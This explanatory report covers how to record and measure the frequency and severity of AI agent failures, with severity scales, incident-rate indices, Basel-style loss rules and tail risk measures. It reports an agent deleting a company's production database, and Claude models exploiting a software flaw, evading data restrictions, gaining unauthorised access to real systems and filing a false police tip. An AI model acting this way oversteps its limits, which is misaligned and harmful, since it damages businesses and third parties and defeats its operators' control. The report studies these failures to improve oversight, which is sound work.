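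This is fairly good evidence that common violations have become rarer, but weak evidence about the rarest ones. Each model has 130 standard runs on τ-bench, from 26 tasks with five attempts each. The support agent's moderate failures happen once in 10,000 tasks, so a test of that size would almost certainly include no moderate failures, let alone severe ones.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the harness can matter. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Where possible, the researchers ran the models at a setting that reduces randomness, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. They did not test deliberate attacks. Almost every agent looked safer after they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, so the choice of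 tasks also affected the results.

### Incidents have grown more slowly than usage

Road-safety statisticians divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to calculate a similar rate for AI from public data for 2023 to 2025. No source records both incidents and usage across the industry, so they built an index of each and compared how fast the two grew.

The incident index averages four series: entries in a public incident database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across providers, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

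Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two of the data series. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so its incident index contained only company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

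These checks show that no single series produces the result, but they cannot correct for a bias that many of the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that public reports miss a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. If the share of incidents captured in the records in 2025 was one fifth of the share in 2023, that alone could explain the whole decline.

The incident index also mixes actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and claims that courts have not decided. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times while daily messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell about 12%. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because better detection may have raised the number of actions. The paper calls the evidence "directional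 but not definitive" and points out that three annual figures cannot establish a statistical trend.

The number of incidents can also rise while the ratio falls. The incident index still almost quadrupled in two years, and it counts a trivial complaint the same as a ruinous loss.

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are rising. They contrast Air Canada's dispute over a discount with later lawsuits. In one, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect that some pending lawsuits over deaths could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

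This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few selected cases, and the amounts are claims or forecasts, not recorded payments. The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. If losses followed the 80/20 distribution from the previous section, 3.77 times as many incidents would roughly triple the typical largest loss. The increase from a disputed airfare to a claim for tens of millions is far larger. The better explanation may be that companies now use AI where mistakes cost more, as Trout and colleagues suggest.

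The authors have a commercial interest in these conclusions. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. A falling incident rate makes AI look insurable, and growing losses give companies a reason to buy cover. But the report explains the index's method and weaknesses, so readers can judge much of the analysis themselves.

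### The PocketOS deletion and its uncertain cost

The PocketOS deletion described earlier shows how hard it can be to quantify even one well-documented loss. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that customers use the company's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and that some could not operate without it. Aquino reports that Crane learned of the damage as his phone filled with messages about failing systems.

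In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account published by PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the agent's access token was so powerful because Railway's setup process did not make clear which token to choose, although narrower ones existed. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which deleted the volume at once.

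The deletion also removed the backups from view, so they appeared to be gone, but Railway recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovered data came from them. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the software interface and also delayed the deletion of backups.

The harm from the nine-second mistake therefore depended on whether Railway could recover the data. If it had been unable to, PocketOS might have lost its customers' records permanently. The known harm was an interruption of more than a day, the recovery work and the disruption to rental companies. None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for that harm. A loss record completed on the first evening would have described a catastrophe rather than the much smaller loss known after the recovery.

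Crane and Railway each had a reason to emphasise the other's or the agent's part in the failure, but they agree on the main facts of how the deletion happened.

### Why cases do not give a frequency

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. It can include only incidents that someone makes public. Crane made the deletion public himself, but another company might have restored its data quietly to avoid alarming customers. Deletions are also easier to notice than slow corruption of records, so the database may overrepresent deletions.

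*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a review of agent failures by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents of real-world damage, with deletion of data or code the most common type. Its category counts are inconsistent. A chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, while the text gives 65 and 19, and the chart's categories add up to 138 rather than 137.

Even a perfect count of incidents would need a denominator to give a rate. If 137 incidents came from 100 million tasks, the rate would be about 1.4 per million, but if they came from 100 billion tasks, it would be about 1.4 per billion. Tasks may also be the wrong denominator, since an agent that cannot delete anything adds nothing to the risk of deletion.

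A single case proves that a kind of loss can happen and often shows how. After the PocketOS case, a company can check whether its own agents can reach a token that permits deletion, and whether its backups would survive a deletion. After the accounting agent case, it can check whether anything would stop an agent stuck in a loop from spending money. To learn how often such failures occur in its own system, it has to count the tasks in which they could have happened.

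## Recording failures so that their severity can be measured

A company can measure how bad its agent's failures are only if staff record them the same way each time. It should write the rules for recording them before the first serious failure, because people who invent categories during a crisis tend to fit them to that case. The Basel Committee has for years required larger banks to collect data on their operational losses, with documented procedures and regular reviews by auditors. Banks use this data to calculate how much capital they must hold, so an AI operator has to adapt the rules, but they settle many practical questions about how to record losses.

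### Incidents and near misses

An incident is a recorded event in which the system caused harm or loss. A near miss is an event that could have caused a severe loss but did no harm, either by luck or because someone or something stopped it in time.

Public definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD and EU AI Act definitions cover only harm that occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions and lists the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem. A company can avoid having to settle this by recording both in one log, with a field that marks each entry as one or the other.

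The team operating an AI system has to decide which harmless events to log. If a permission system refuses an agent's request to delete a file, the safeguard has worked as intended, and recording every such refusal would fill the log with trivial events. One workable rule is to record a near miss when only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented a severe loss.

Each near miss needs two ratings, one for the harm it did and one for the harm it could have done, because a single rating can't record both. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-level scale, Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5.

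Near misses easily go unrecorded because nobody has a loss to complain about. Software can log some of them automatically, such as cancelled deletions and reversed payments, and staff can report the rest on a short form. International aviation rules require blame-free investigations of near misses, which gives people less reason to keep quiet. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

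### A scale with five levels

The scale below would suit the company behind the support agent. Its levels depend on consequences, and the cause belongs in a separate field, because a typing error and a deliberate attack can do the same damage.

| Level | Loss | People harmed | Reversibility | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $1,000 | A few, briefly inconvenienced | Staff can undo it within a day | None |
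| Moderate | $1,000 to $50,000 | Up to 100 | Staff can undo it within a week | A contract claim to answer |
| Serious | $50,000 to $500,000 | 100 to 10,000, or lasting harm to one | Staff can undo only part of it | Notice to customers or a regulator |
| Severe | $500,000 to $4 million | Over 10,000, or serious injury to one | Permanent loss of important records | A report under a law on serious AI incidents |
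| Critical | Over $4 million | A death, or serious injury to several | Permanent, and a client cannot continue in business | An order to stop operating |

Each event gets the highest severity level it reaches in any column. By money alone, the support agent's $20 failure is minor, its $2,000 failure is moderate and its $1.5 million failure is severe. The critical level starts at $4 million because a larger loss would exhaust the company's reserve. A company with a different reserve should choose a different limit.

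Numerical limits help two people give the same failure the same severity rating. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four severity levels for networks such as telecoms and power. Its "high" level covers "significant disruptions" and its "moderate" level covers regional outages, so a large regional outage could fit either. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, use limits that staff can check. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration over 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000.

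The highest-column rule can understate the severity of an event that causes several kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues tried their own criteria on ten incidents, including a flood of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Both of these cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. The test was small and relied on the researchers' judgement, but any scale that rates each kind of harm separately would have the same problem. Reviewers should therefore be able to raise an event by one level if they write down why.

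The levels do not need numerical weights like those in the Princeton agent tests, because each record also includes an estimate of the loss. Public data are of little use for measuring severity. In September 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that neither of the two main public incident databases had a field for severity or cause.

### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system. The term covers a malfunction or incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

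- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The Act takes effect in stages, so a company needs to check whether and when the duty applies to its system.

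California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies only to developers of frontier models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or alters a model's weights (its learned parameters), injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. Gomez and colleagues' summary of the clause on weights also includes property damage, but the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote does not, so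 anyone relying on that clause would need to check the statute.

Neither law can replace a company's own severity scale. The EU definition leaves out near misses. According to Gomez and colleagues, an event counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion. That sum is 250 times the support agent company's reserve, so a loss far below the threshold could bankrupt the company.

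Legal terms are also hard to apply from a system log. An engineer can see that the agent closed an account but can't easily judge whether this infringed a fundamental right. The first report should therefore record only whether a law might apply, and a lawyer should decide whether it does. Because deadlines can be as short as a day, the lawyer needs to see the report before the investigation finishes.

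### Three failures on the scale

Suppose the support agent causes three unusual events in one month. In the first, it emails a pharmacy's order history, which names 1,200 patients, to the wrong customer. Staff time and legal advice cost $9,000. The recipient agrees to delete the file but may have copied it, and the company has to notify the patients.

In the second case, the agent tells the hosting provider to delete a client's database. The provider holds deletions for 48 hours, and on the second day an employee looking for something else notices the request and cancels it.

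The loss from the third event is disputed. The agent deletes a wholesaler's order records, and 80 of the wholesaler's employees cannot work normally until the company restores a backup nine hours later. The wholesaler claims $700,000 in lost sales. The company believes most buyers ordered the next day instead.

| Event | Loss | People harmed | Reversibility | Legal duty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
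| Patients' orders sent to a stranger | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Deletion cancelled by chance | Minor | None | Minor | None | Minor, potentially severe |
| Wholesaler's outage | Moderate to severe | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Severe, provisionally |

If severity were rated by money alone, the leak would rank two levels below the most pessimistic rating of the outage. The cancelled deletion cost almost nothing, but it is a near miss because the delay could not have prevented the loss by itself. Someone had to notice the deletion in time, and there was no alert to prompt anyone to look.

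### Estimating the loss and revising it

The company should estimate each part of the loss from the wholesaler's outage separately, with a low, an expected and a high value, because a single figure would hide the disputed claim. Its lawyers think there is a 20% chance of paying about $400,000 on that claim, which gives an expected cost of $80,000.

| Item | Low | Expected | High |
|---|---|---|---|
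| Staff time | $5,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Credit due under the contract | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Legal fees | $5,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Wholesaler's claim | $0 | $80,000 | $700,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $131,000 | $787,000 |

Each of the three totals falls into a different severity level. The first report should use the high total, because a slow response to a severe failure is usually worse than an unnecessary meeting. When the company adds up losses across many events, it should use the expected value, because a sum of worst cases would greatly exaggerate the total.

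A log full of high first ratings, based on early impressions like those of the PocketOS deletion, would make recent months look worse than they were. Staff should therefore label each first rating "provisional". A reviewer can revise it after a week, after three months and when any claim closes, keeping the old ratings and the reasons for each change. The company can later compare first and final ratings to learn whether its staff tend to guess too high or too low.

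Suppose the company settles the claim for $150,000 and pays $20,000 in legal fees. Staff time and the contract credit bring the loss to $206,000, and the reviewer lowers the event's rating from severe to serious. A year later, an insurer reimburses the company $60,000.

The Basel Committee calls the loss before any recovery the gross loss and the loss after recovery the net loss. In this example, they are $206,000 and $146,000. Banks must be able to identify both, and they can subtract a recovery only after they receive the money. Their capital calculation uses the net loss, which suits a rule about a bank's own finances. An AI operator should measure severity by the gross loss, because an insurance payment doesn't make the failure any less damaging.

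The Basel rules also prevent double counting when an estimate changes. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a legal case and settles it the next year for €1.2 million, it adds only €200,000 to its losses. Likewise, the revision from $131,000 to $206,000 adds $75,000 to the support agent's record.

### Harms without a price

A company has good reason to put a price on a harm when it has an invoice, a contract or a history of similar settlements. Without such evidence, two careful analysts may produce very different figures, and whichever figure the company records will look more certain than it is.

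Abbas and colleagues propose ranking harms that nobody can price, but they don't say when to give up on a price. One possible test is in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), who decline to estimate how much harm occurred if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. A company could apply the same limit to money. If reasonable estimates of the loss from exposing one patient's records run from $100 to $50,000, the incident report should have a severity level and a description but no price, and the total loss should carry a note that it excludes this harm.

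Ranking harms by severity also involves moral judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale treats unlike harms as comparable and works best for harms that are easy to count, such as property damage. None of their severity descriptions fit psychological distress or loss of dignity well. They suggest rating an event higher if it affects vulnerable people, since a false medical answer or a deepfake may harm a child more than an adult.

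It is often better to record reputational damage as a written description than as a dollar amount. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* includes fines and settlements in its definition of operational risk but excludes reputational risk. A company could record a dollar amount only when a customer cancels a contract and names the failure as the reason.

### Small losses and old losses

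Banks must include any event with a net loss of at least €20,000, and national supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. The threshold applies to an event's total net loss across years, so under the €20,000 threshold a bank must include an event that costs €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next.

A similar limit would leave all of the support agent's minor and moderate failures out of the records, although they account for all of its losses in a month with no severe failure. It would also leave out near misses. But writing a full report on each of 2,000 minor failures a month would waste staff time. The company could write a full report on every near miss and every failure that is moderate or worse, and log only the monthly number and total cost of minor failures.

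The Basel rules call for ten years of data, or at least five when a bank first adopts the method. A long history suits rare events. For example, the support agent has only about a 0.25% chance of going five years without a severe failure. But an agent's model, tools and permissions may change several times a year, so a failure from three years ago may be a poor guide to the current version. National supervisors can also decide that past losses will not affect a bank's capital requirement, so a long loss history is not indispensable under the rules.

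An AI operator should keep old failure records and label each one with the agent's version and permissions at the time. A bank can exclude a loss as no longer relevant only if it shows that no similar exposure remains and its supervisor approves. A similar rule for AI operators would stop a manager from removing an embarrassing failure from the record just because the team has fixed it.

### Logging the exposure

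A company can seldom reconstruct exposure after a failure, so its software should log exposure every day. For the support agent, the log would contain the number of tasks, refunds, account edits and deletions, and the value of the refunds. It should also show in how many tasks the agent had permission to delete something, whether or not it did. Keeping separate counts for each version lets the company check whether an update changed the failure rate.

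Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for matching failures to exposure. The analyst specifies who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. For the support agent, the analyst might ask, "Among tasks in which the agent could delete client records, how many ended in a wrong deletion each quarter?" Writing the question out shows that the denominator should exclude thousands of delivery enquiries.

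### Grouping failures with one cause

The Basel Committee tells banks to treat all losses with a common trigger or root cause as a single event. For example, if a data breach leads to fraud against many customers, the bank combines the refunds and the cost of new cards into one loss.

Grouping failures into events can change both their frequency and their severity. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the support agent harms three large clients on one day. These are three severe failures of $1.5 million each if counted separately, but one critical failure of $4.5 million, more than the company's reserve, if counted together. The log should have an entry for each client and link all three to one parent event, so that an analyst can count them either way.

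Small failures can add up to a larger one. If an error in a policy file makes the agent overpay 1,500 refunds by $20 each, the overpayments together are one moderate failure of $30,000. Gomez and colleagues describe a much worse case, in which users of the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. They estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole pattern rates 4 or 5.

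No standard rule exists for where one event ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure counts once or many times and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments. Each company has to choose a rule, including how far apart two related failures can be and still count as one event. If it later changes the rule, it should regroup the old entries, or the trend will partly reflect the change of rule.

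Some harms never form a distinct event. An agent might give slightly worse answers every day to customers who write in a second language, with no single answer bad enough to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by measuring the usual rate and responding when it exceeds a set tolerance. That requires enough data to establish the usual rate and somebody to decide that this rate is acceptable.

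### Why the number of reports can mislead

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines three things: how much people use the system, how often it fails and how likely a failure is to be reported. In the simplest case, the count is the product of all three:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose the support agent handles 200,000 tasks in a month and has a moderate failure once in 10,000 tasks. Staff report 40% of these 20 failures, so the log contains eight incidents. A year later, the agent handles 400,000 tasks a month and has a moderate failure once in 20,000, so there are still 20 failures, but better training has led staff to report 80% of them. The number of logged incidents has doubled to 16 even though the agent's failure rate has halved.

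Mengesha and colleagues studied a real case of this problem. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations where US users sought support about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
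| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate of harm fell by almost half. Harmful responses still increased by about 1.6 million, so the falling rate did not mean that fewer people were at risk.

These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every major chatbot, including companion apps that may behave quite differently. After allowing for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a probability of about 59% that exposure rose but the rate of harm did not, and about 10% that both rose. They assigned the remainder to no clear classification. The case is stronger evidence that a raw count can mislead than that chatbots became safer.

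A steady reporting bias matters less for trends, because it affects each period equally. To check whether the bias is steady, the support agent's operator could have reviewers examine 2,000 random tasks each month. They should find about 20 minor failures. If staff had already reported eight of those, the reporting share would be 40%. The same sample would contain a moderate failure only about once every five months. For costly failures, reviewers need to check every large refund and every deletion, and compare the log with complaints and restored backups.

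Automatic monitoring also misses failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services (Yan and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues), people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. These figures don't include failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several failures that the company discovered late. In these cases, its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

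One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not prohibit filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

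Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On the sample scale, the event would rate as minor for actual harm but serious for potential harm, because a believable tip could have misdirected a murder investigation. A panel that counted completed tasks could have recorded the run as a success.

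An earlier report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows that even a deliberate search can miss failures. During security tests, a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of runs) in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the batch only in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

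Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking its own work, and models often overlook mistakes they would make themselves.

The two searches also show how much the incident rate depends on which runs are counted as exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because the wider search included a huge number of runs with no sign of internet access. The first is closer to the risk of a security test with a live connection.

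An operator cannot count on victims to report such failures. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had detected the activity. The operator therefore has to keep its logs long enough to search them again whenever it discovers a new kind of failure. It can test the search by planting known failures in the logs. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted cases, the search probably misses around 10% of similar failures, though it may miss a larger share of other kinds.

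Because some failures are discovered late, each record needs more than one date. The Basel rules require banks to record when an event occurred or began (if known), when they discovered it, and when the loss entered the accounts. An AI operator should also record when it told the people affected, to separate slow detection from slow notification in a case like the police tip. Banks assign losses to periods by the accounting date, but an operator calculating a failure rate should use the date of occurrence, so that each failure is counted in the same month as the tasks that could have produced it. If failures typically take two months to surface, the counts for the latest two months will be too low, and the operator should mark them as incomplete.

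## Percentiles, expected shortfall and other measures of the tail

A loss record can hold thousands of entries, but a dashboard has room for only a few summary figures. Several measures describe the largest losses, and the same agent can look very different depending on which one is used.

### Six measures and the data they need

In the table below, L is the loss on one task, which is zero if nothing fails.

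| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| High percentile, or value at risk | The smallest x for which the chance that L ≤ x is at least q | What loss do all but the worst cases stay within? |
| Expected shortfall | The average of L over the worst share a of cases | How bad are the worst cases on average? |
| Largest loss | max(L₁, …, Lₙ) | What is the worst loss so far? |
| Count above a threshold | The number of losses with L > u | How often do losses exceed an amount that matters? |
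| Average severity | Total loss ÷ number of failures | How much does a failure cost on average? |
| Share from the costliest 1% | Cost of the costliest 1% of tasks ÷ total cost | How concentrated is the cost? |

The next table applies these measures to the support agent, which handles 200,000 tasks a month and causes about 2,000 minor failures ($20 each), 20 moderate ones ($2,000 each) and 0.1 severe ones ($1.5 million each). The last row includes operating cost.

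| Measure | Month with no severe failure | Month with one | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p99 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $40 | $790 | $115 |
| Largest loss | $2,000 | $1.5 million | Grows with the number of tasks |
| Losses above $500,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 a month |
| Average severity | $40 | $782 | $114 |
| Share from the costliest 1% | 50% | 95% | 74% |

The largest loss is easy to find if the record is complete, but it depends heavily on how much work the record covers. The support agent's largest loss is a severe failure in about 10% of months but 70% of years. For the same reason, a busy team will tend to report a larger maximum than a quiet one, even if both run the same agent.

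Counting losses above a threshold requires little more than a complete log and a threshold chosen in advance. The count's precision depends on how many losses exceed the threshold. The support agent has 20 losses a month above $1,000, which is enough for a doubling to be noticeable. Losses above $500,000 are so rare that the count will usually be zero, and the next section describes how to interpret a zero.

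Average severity can improve while the agent gets worse. If minor failures doubled to 4,000 a month, losses in a month with no severe failure would rise from $80,000 to $120,000, but average severity would fall from $40 to $30. A dashboard that includes average severity should therefore also show the number of failures.

The share of total cost from the costliest 1% of tasks can mislead in a similar way. If the company halved its operating cost to $0.20 a task, the share in a quiet month would rise from 50% to 67%, even though failures had become no more frequent or costly. The measure is more useful for finding waste. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that 5% of one agent's runs used 83% of its tokens, so an engineer would look at those runs first.

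### What lies beyond a percentile

A percentile marks where the tail begins, regardless of how large the losses beyond it are. If each severe failure cost $1.5 billion instead of $1.5 million, the support agent's p99 would still be $20, but its expected shortfall would rise from $115 to about $75,000.

Choosing a higher percentile helps less than one might expect. The table compares four percentiles with the expected shortfall of the cases beyond them.

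| Worst share of tasks | Percentile where it begins | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | p99: $20 | $115 |
| 0.1% | p99.9: $20 | $968 |
| 0.01% | p99.99: $2,000 | $9,490 |
| 0.0001% | p99.9999: $2,000 | $751,000 |

Even p99.9999 does not reflect the severe failure, which occurs in only one task in two million. A percentile high enough to include it would be very hard to estimate. Out of n tasks, about n × (1 − q) lie beyond the percentile q. In a month of the agent's tasks, that is 2,000 tasks beyond p99 and 20 beyond p99.99, but only 0.2 beyond p99.9999. The company would need about 20 million tasks, or more than eight years of operation, to record ten severe failures.

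Percentiles can also be unstable when losses come in a few fixed sizes. About 1.01% of the agent's tasks fail, which is barely enough to put p99 among the failures. In roughly a third of months, the failure rate will be 1% or below by chance, and the dashboard will show a p99 of $0.

Expected shortfall has the opposite weakness, because it depends so much on the rarest losses. A month's data gives an estimate of about $40 if it contains no severe failure and $790 if it contains one. Neither is close to the true $115, for the same reason that the average cost is never close to $1.55. A full year's data is not much better, giving $40 with no severe failure, $102 with one and $165 with two.

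### Calculating expected shortfall for uneven losses

When many losses are equal, the phrase "average of the worst 1%" doesn't specify which tasks to include. The support agent's worst 1% of tasks in a month is 2,000 tasks, but about 2,020 fail, so the worst 1% must include some of the $20 failures and leave out others.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula that avoids this problem. If v is the percentile where the tail begins and a is the tail's share of all cases, then:

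expected shortfall = v + (average of max(L − v, 0) over all cases) ÷ a

For the support agent's worst 1% of tasks, v is $20. A moderate failure costs $1,980 more than v, and a severe one costs $1,499,980 more. Multiplying each excess by its probability and adding the results gives an average excess of $0.948 per task. Dividing that by 0.01 gives $94.80, and adding v gives an expected shortfall of $114.80.

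Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that losses vary smoothly, with no cluster of losses at exactly the same amount. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the formula is also correct without this assumption, as long as the average loss is finite. An error in the percentile v can't make the result too low if the rest of the calculation is correct, because any other v gives a result at least as high. In the example, using $0 instead of $20 for v raises the result only from $114.80 to $115.

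Other definitions can produce a very different number. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the Basel Committee's rules, defines expected shortfall as the average of potential losses exceeding the value at risk. This makes no difference for smoothly varying trading losses. For the support agent, it would average only the losses above $20 and give about $9,450 instead of $115. A company should check which calculation its software uses.

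### The unit and the period

So far, each case has been a single task. The company could instead add up its costs for each month or year and measure the tail of those totals. The following figures include operating cost.

| Unit | Median | 95th percentile | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | $0.40 | $0.40 | $23.40 |
| One month | $160,000 | $1.66 million | $1.81 million |
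| One year | $3.4 million | $6.4 million | $7.7 million |

The same severe failures don't affect the 95th percentile of cost per task, but they largely determine the 95th percentile of monthly cost. The agent handles 200,000 tasks a month, so a failure that affects one task in two million affects almost one month in ten. A label such as "p95 cost" is therefore ambiguous. The dashboard should state the unit, the period and whether the figure includes losses, for example "95th percentile of total monthly cost, including losses".

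The right period depends on the decision. The company refills its $4 million reserve every January, so it should compare the reserve with a yearly figure. Routine costs and smaller failures come to about $1.9 million a year, and the company pays for these from revenue. At the 95th percentile, that leaves about $4.5 million in severe losses, more than the reserve can cover.

However, longer periods provide fewer observations. Two years of records cover 4.8 million tasks but provide only 24 monthly observations and two yearly ones. At most one or two of the months would lie beyond the 95th percentile. The yearly figures in the table come from the assumed failure rates, and a company could not calculate them directly from its records.

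A small change in the percentile can also greatly change a monthly figure. The 90th-percentile month costs about $185,000 and the 91st-percentile month about $1.65 million, because about 90.5% of months have no severe failure. A manager could make the dashboard look reassuring by choosing the 90th percentile. Expected shortfall changes far less, from $1.66 million for the worst 10% of months to $1.74 million for the worst 9%. Acerbi and Tasche prove that it never jumps when the percentage changes slightly, whatever the distribution of losses.

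### When pooling risks raises a percentile

Suppose the company divides the support agent's work equally between an eastern and a western team, and the teams' severe failures are independent. Each team has a severe failure in about 4.9% of months, and at least one team does in about 9.5% of months. The table shows monthly losses from severe failures alone.

| Measure | East | West | Sum of the two | Whole company |
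|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | $1.65 million |

The 95th percentile shows no risk for either team alone but a $1.5 million risk for the two combined. A company that capped each team's 95th percentile at, say, $100,000 would approve both and still face far more risk than it intended. Managers could also make a risky deployment look safe by splitting it into smaller parts.

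Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have and called a measure with all four "coherent". Applied to losses, the properties are:

- If one activity never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- The risk of two activities together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
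- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.

The two teams show that value at risk lacks the second property. Rockafellar and Uryasev make the same point about investments, where the value at risk of a combined portfolio can be greater than the sum of the values at risk of its parts. Heath, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, warned in a talk with the same title that value at risk can discourage diversification and doesn't allow a firm to divide a risk limit among its activities.

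Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall has all four properties for any distribution with a finite average loss. Therefore, if each team stays within its own limit on expected shortfall, the company as a whole will stay within the sum of the limits. The two teams rarely fail in the same month, so that sum would greatly overstate their combined risk. If their failures always happened together, their combined expected shortfall would be the full $3 million.

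In a shorter paper, *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche argue that a measure that isn't coherent does not deserve to be called a measure of risk. They call it "useless and dangerous" to speak of risk measures that lack coherence, and compare this to speaking of a non-coherent way to measure temperature. That seems too strong, because value at risk behaves well when losses follow a normal distribution, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note, and a percentile can be useful without measuring risk. But the problem arises when losses are rare, large and uneven, so the objection is serious for AI agents that can cause such losses.

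### Why bank regulators changed their measure

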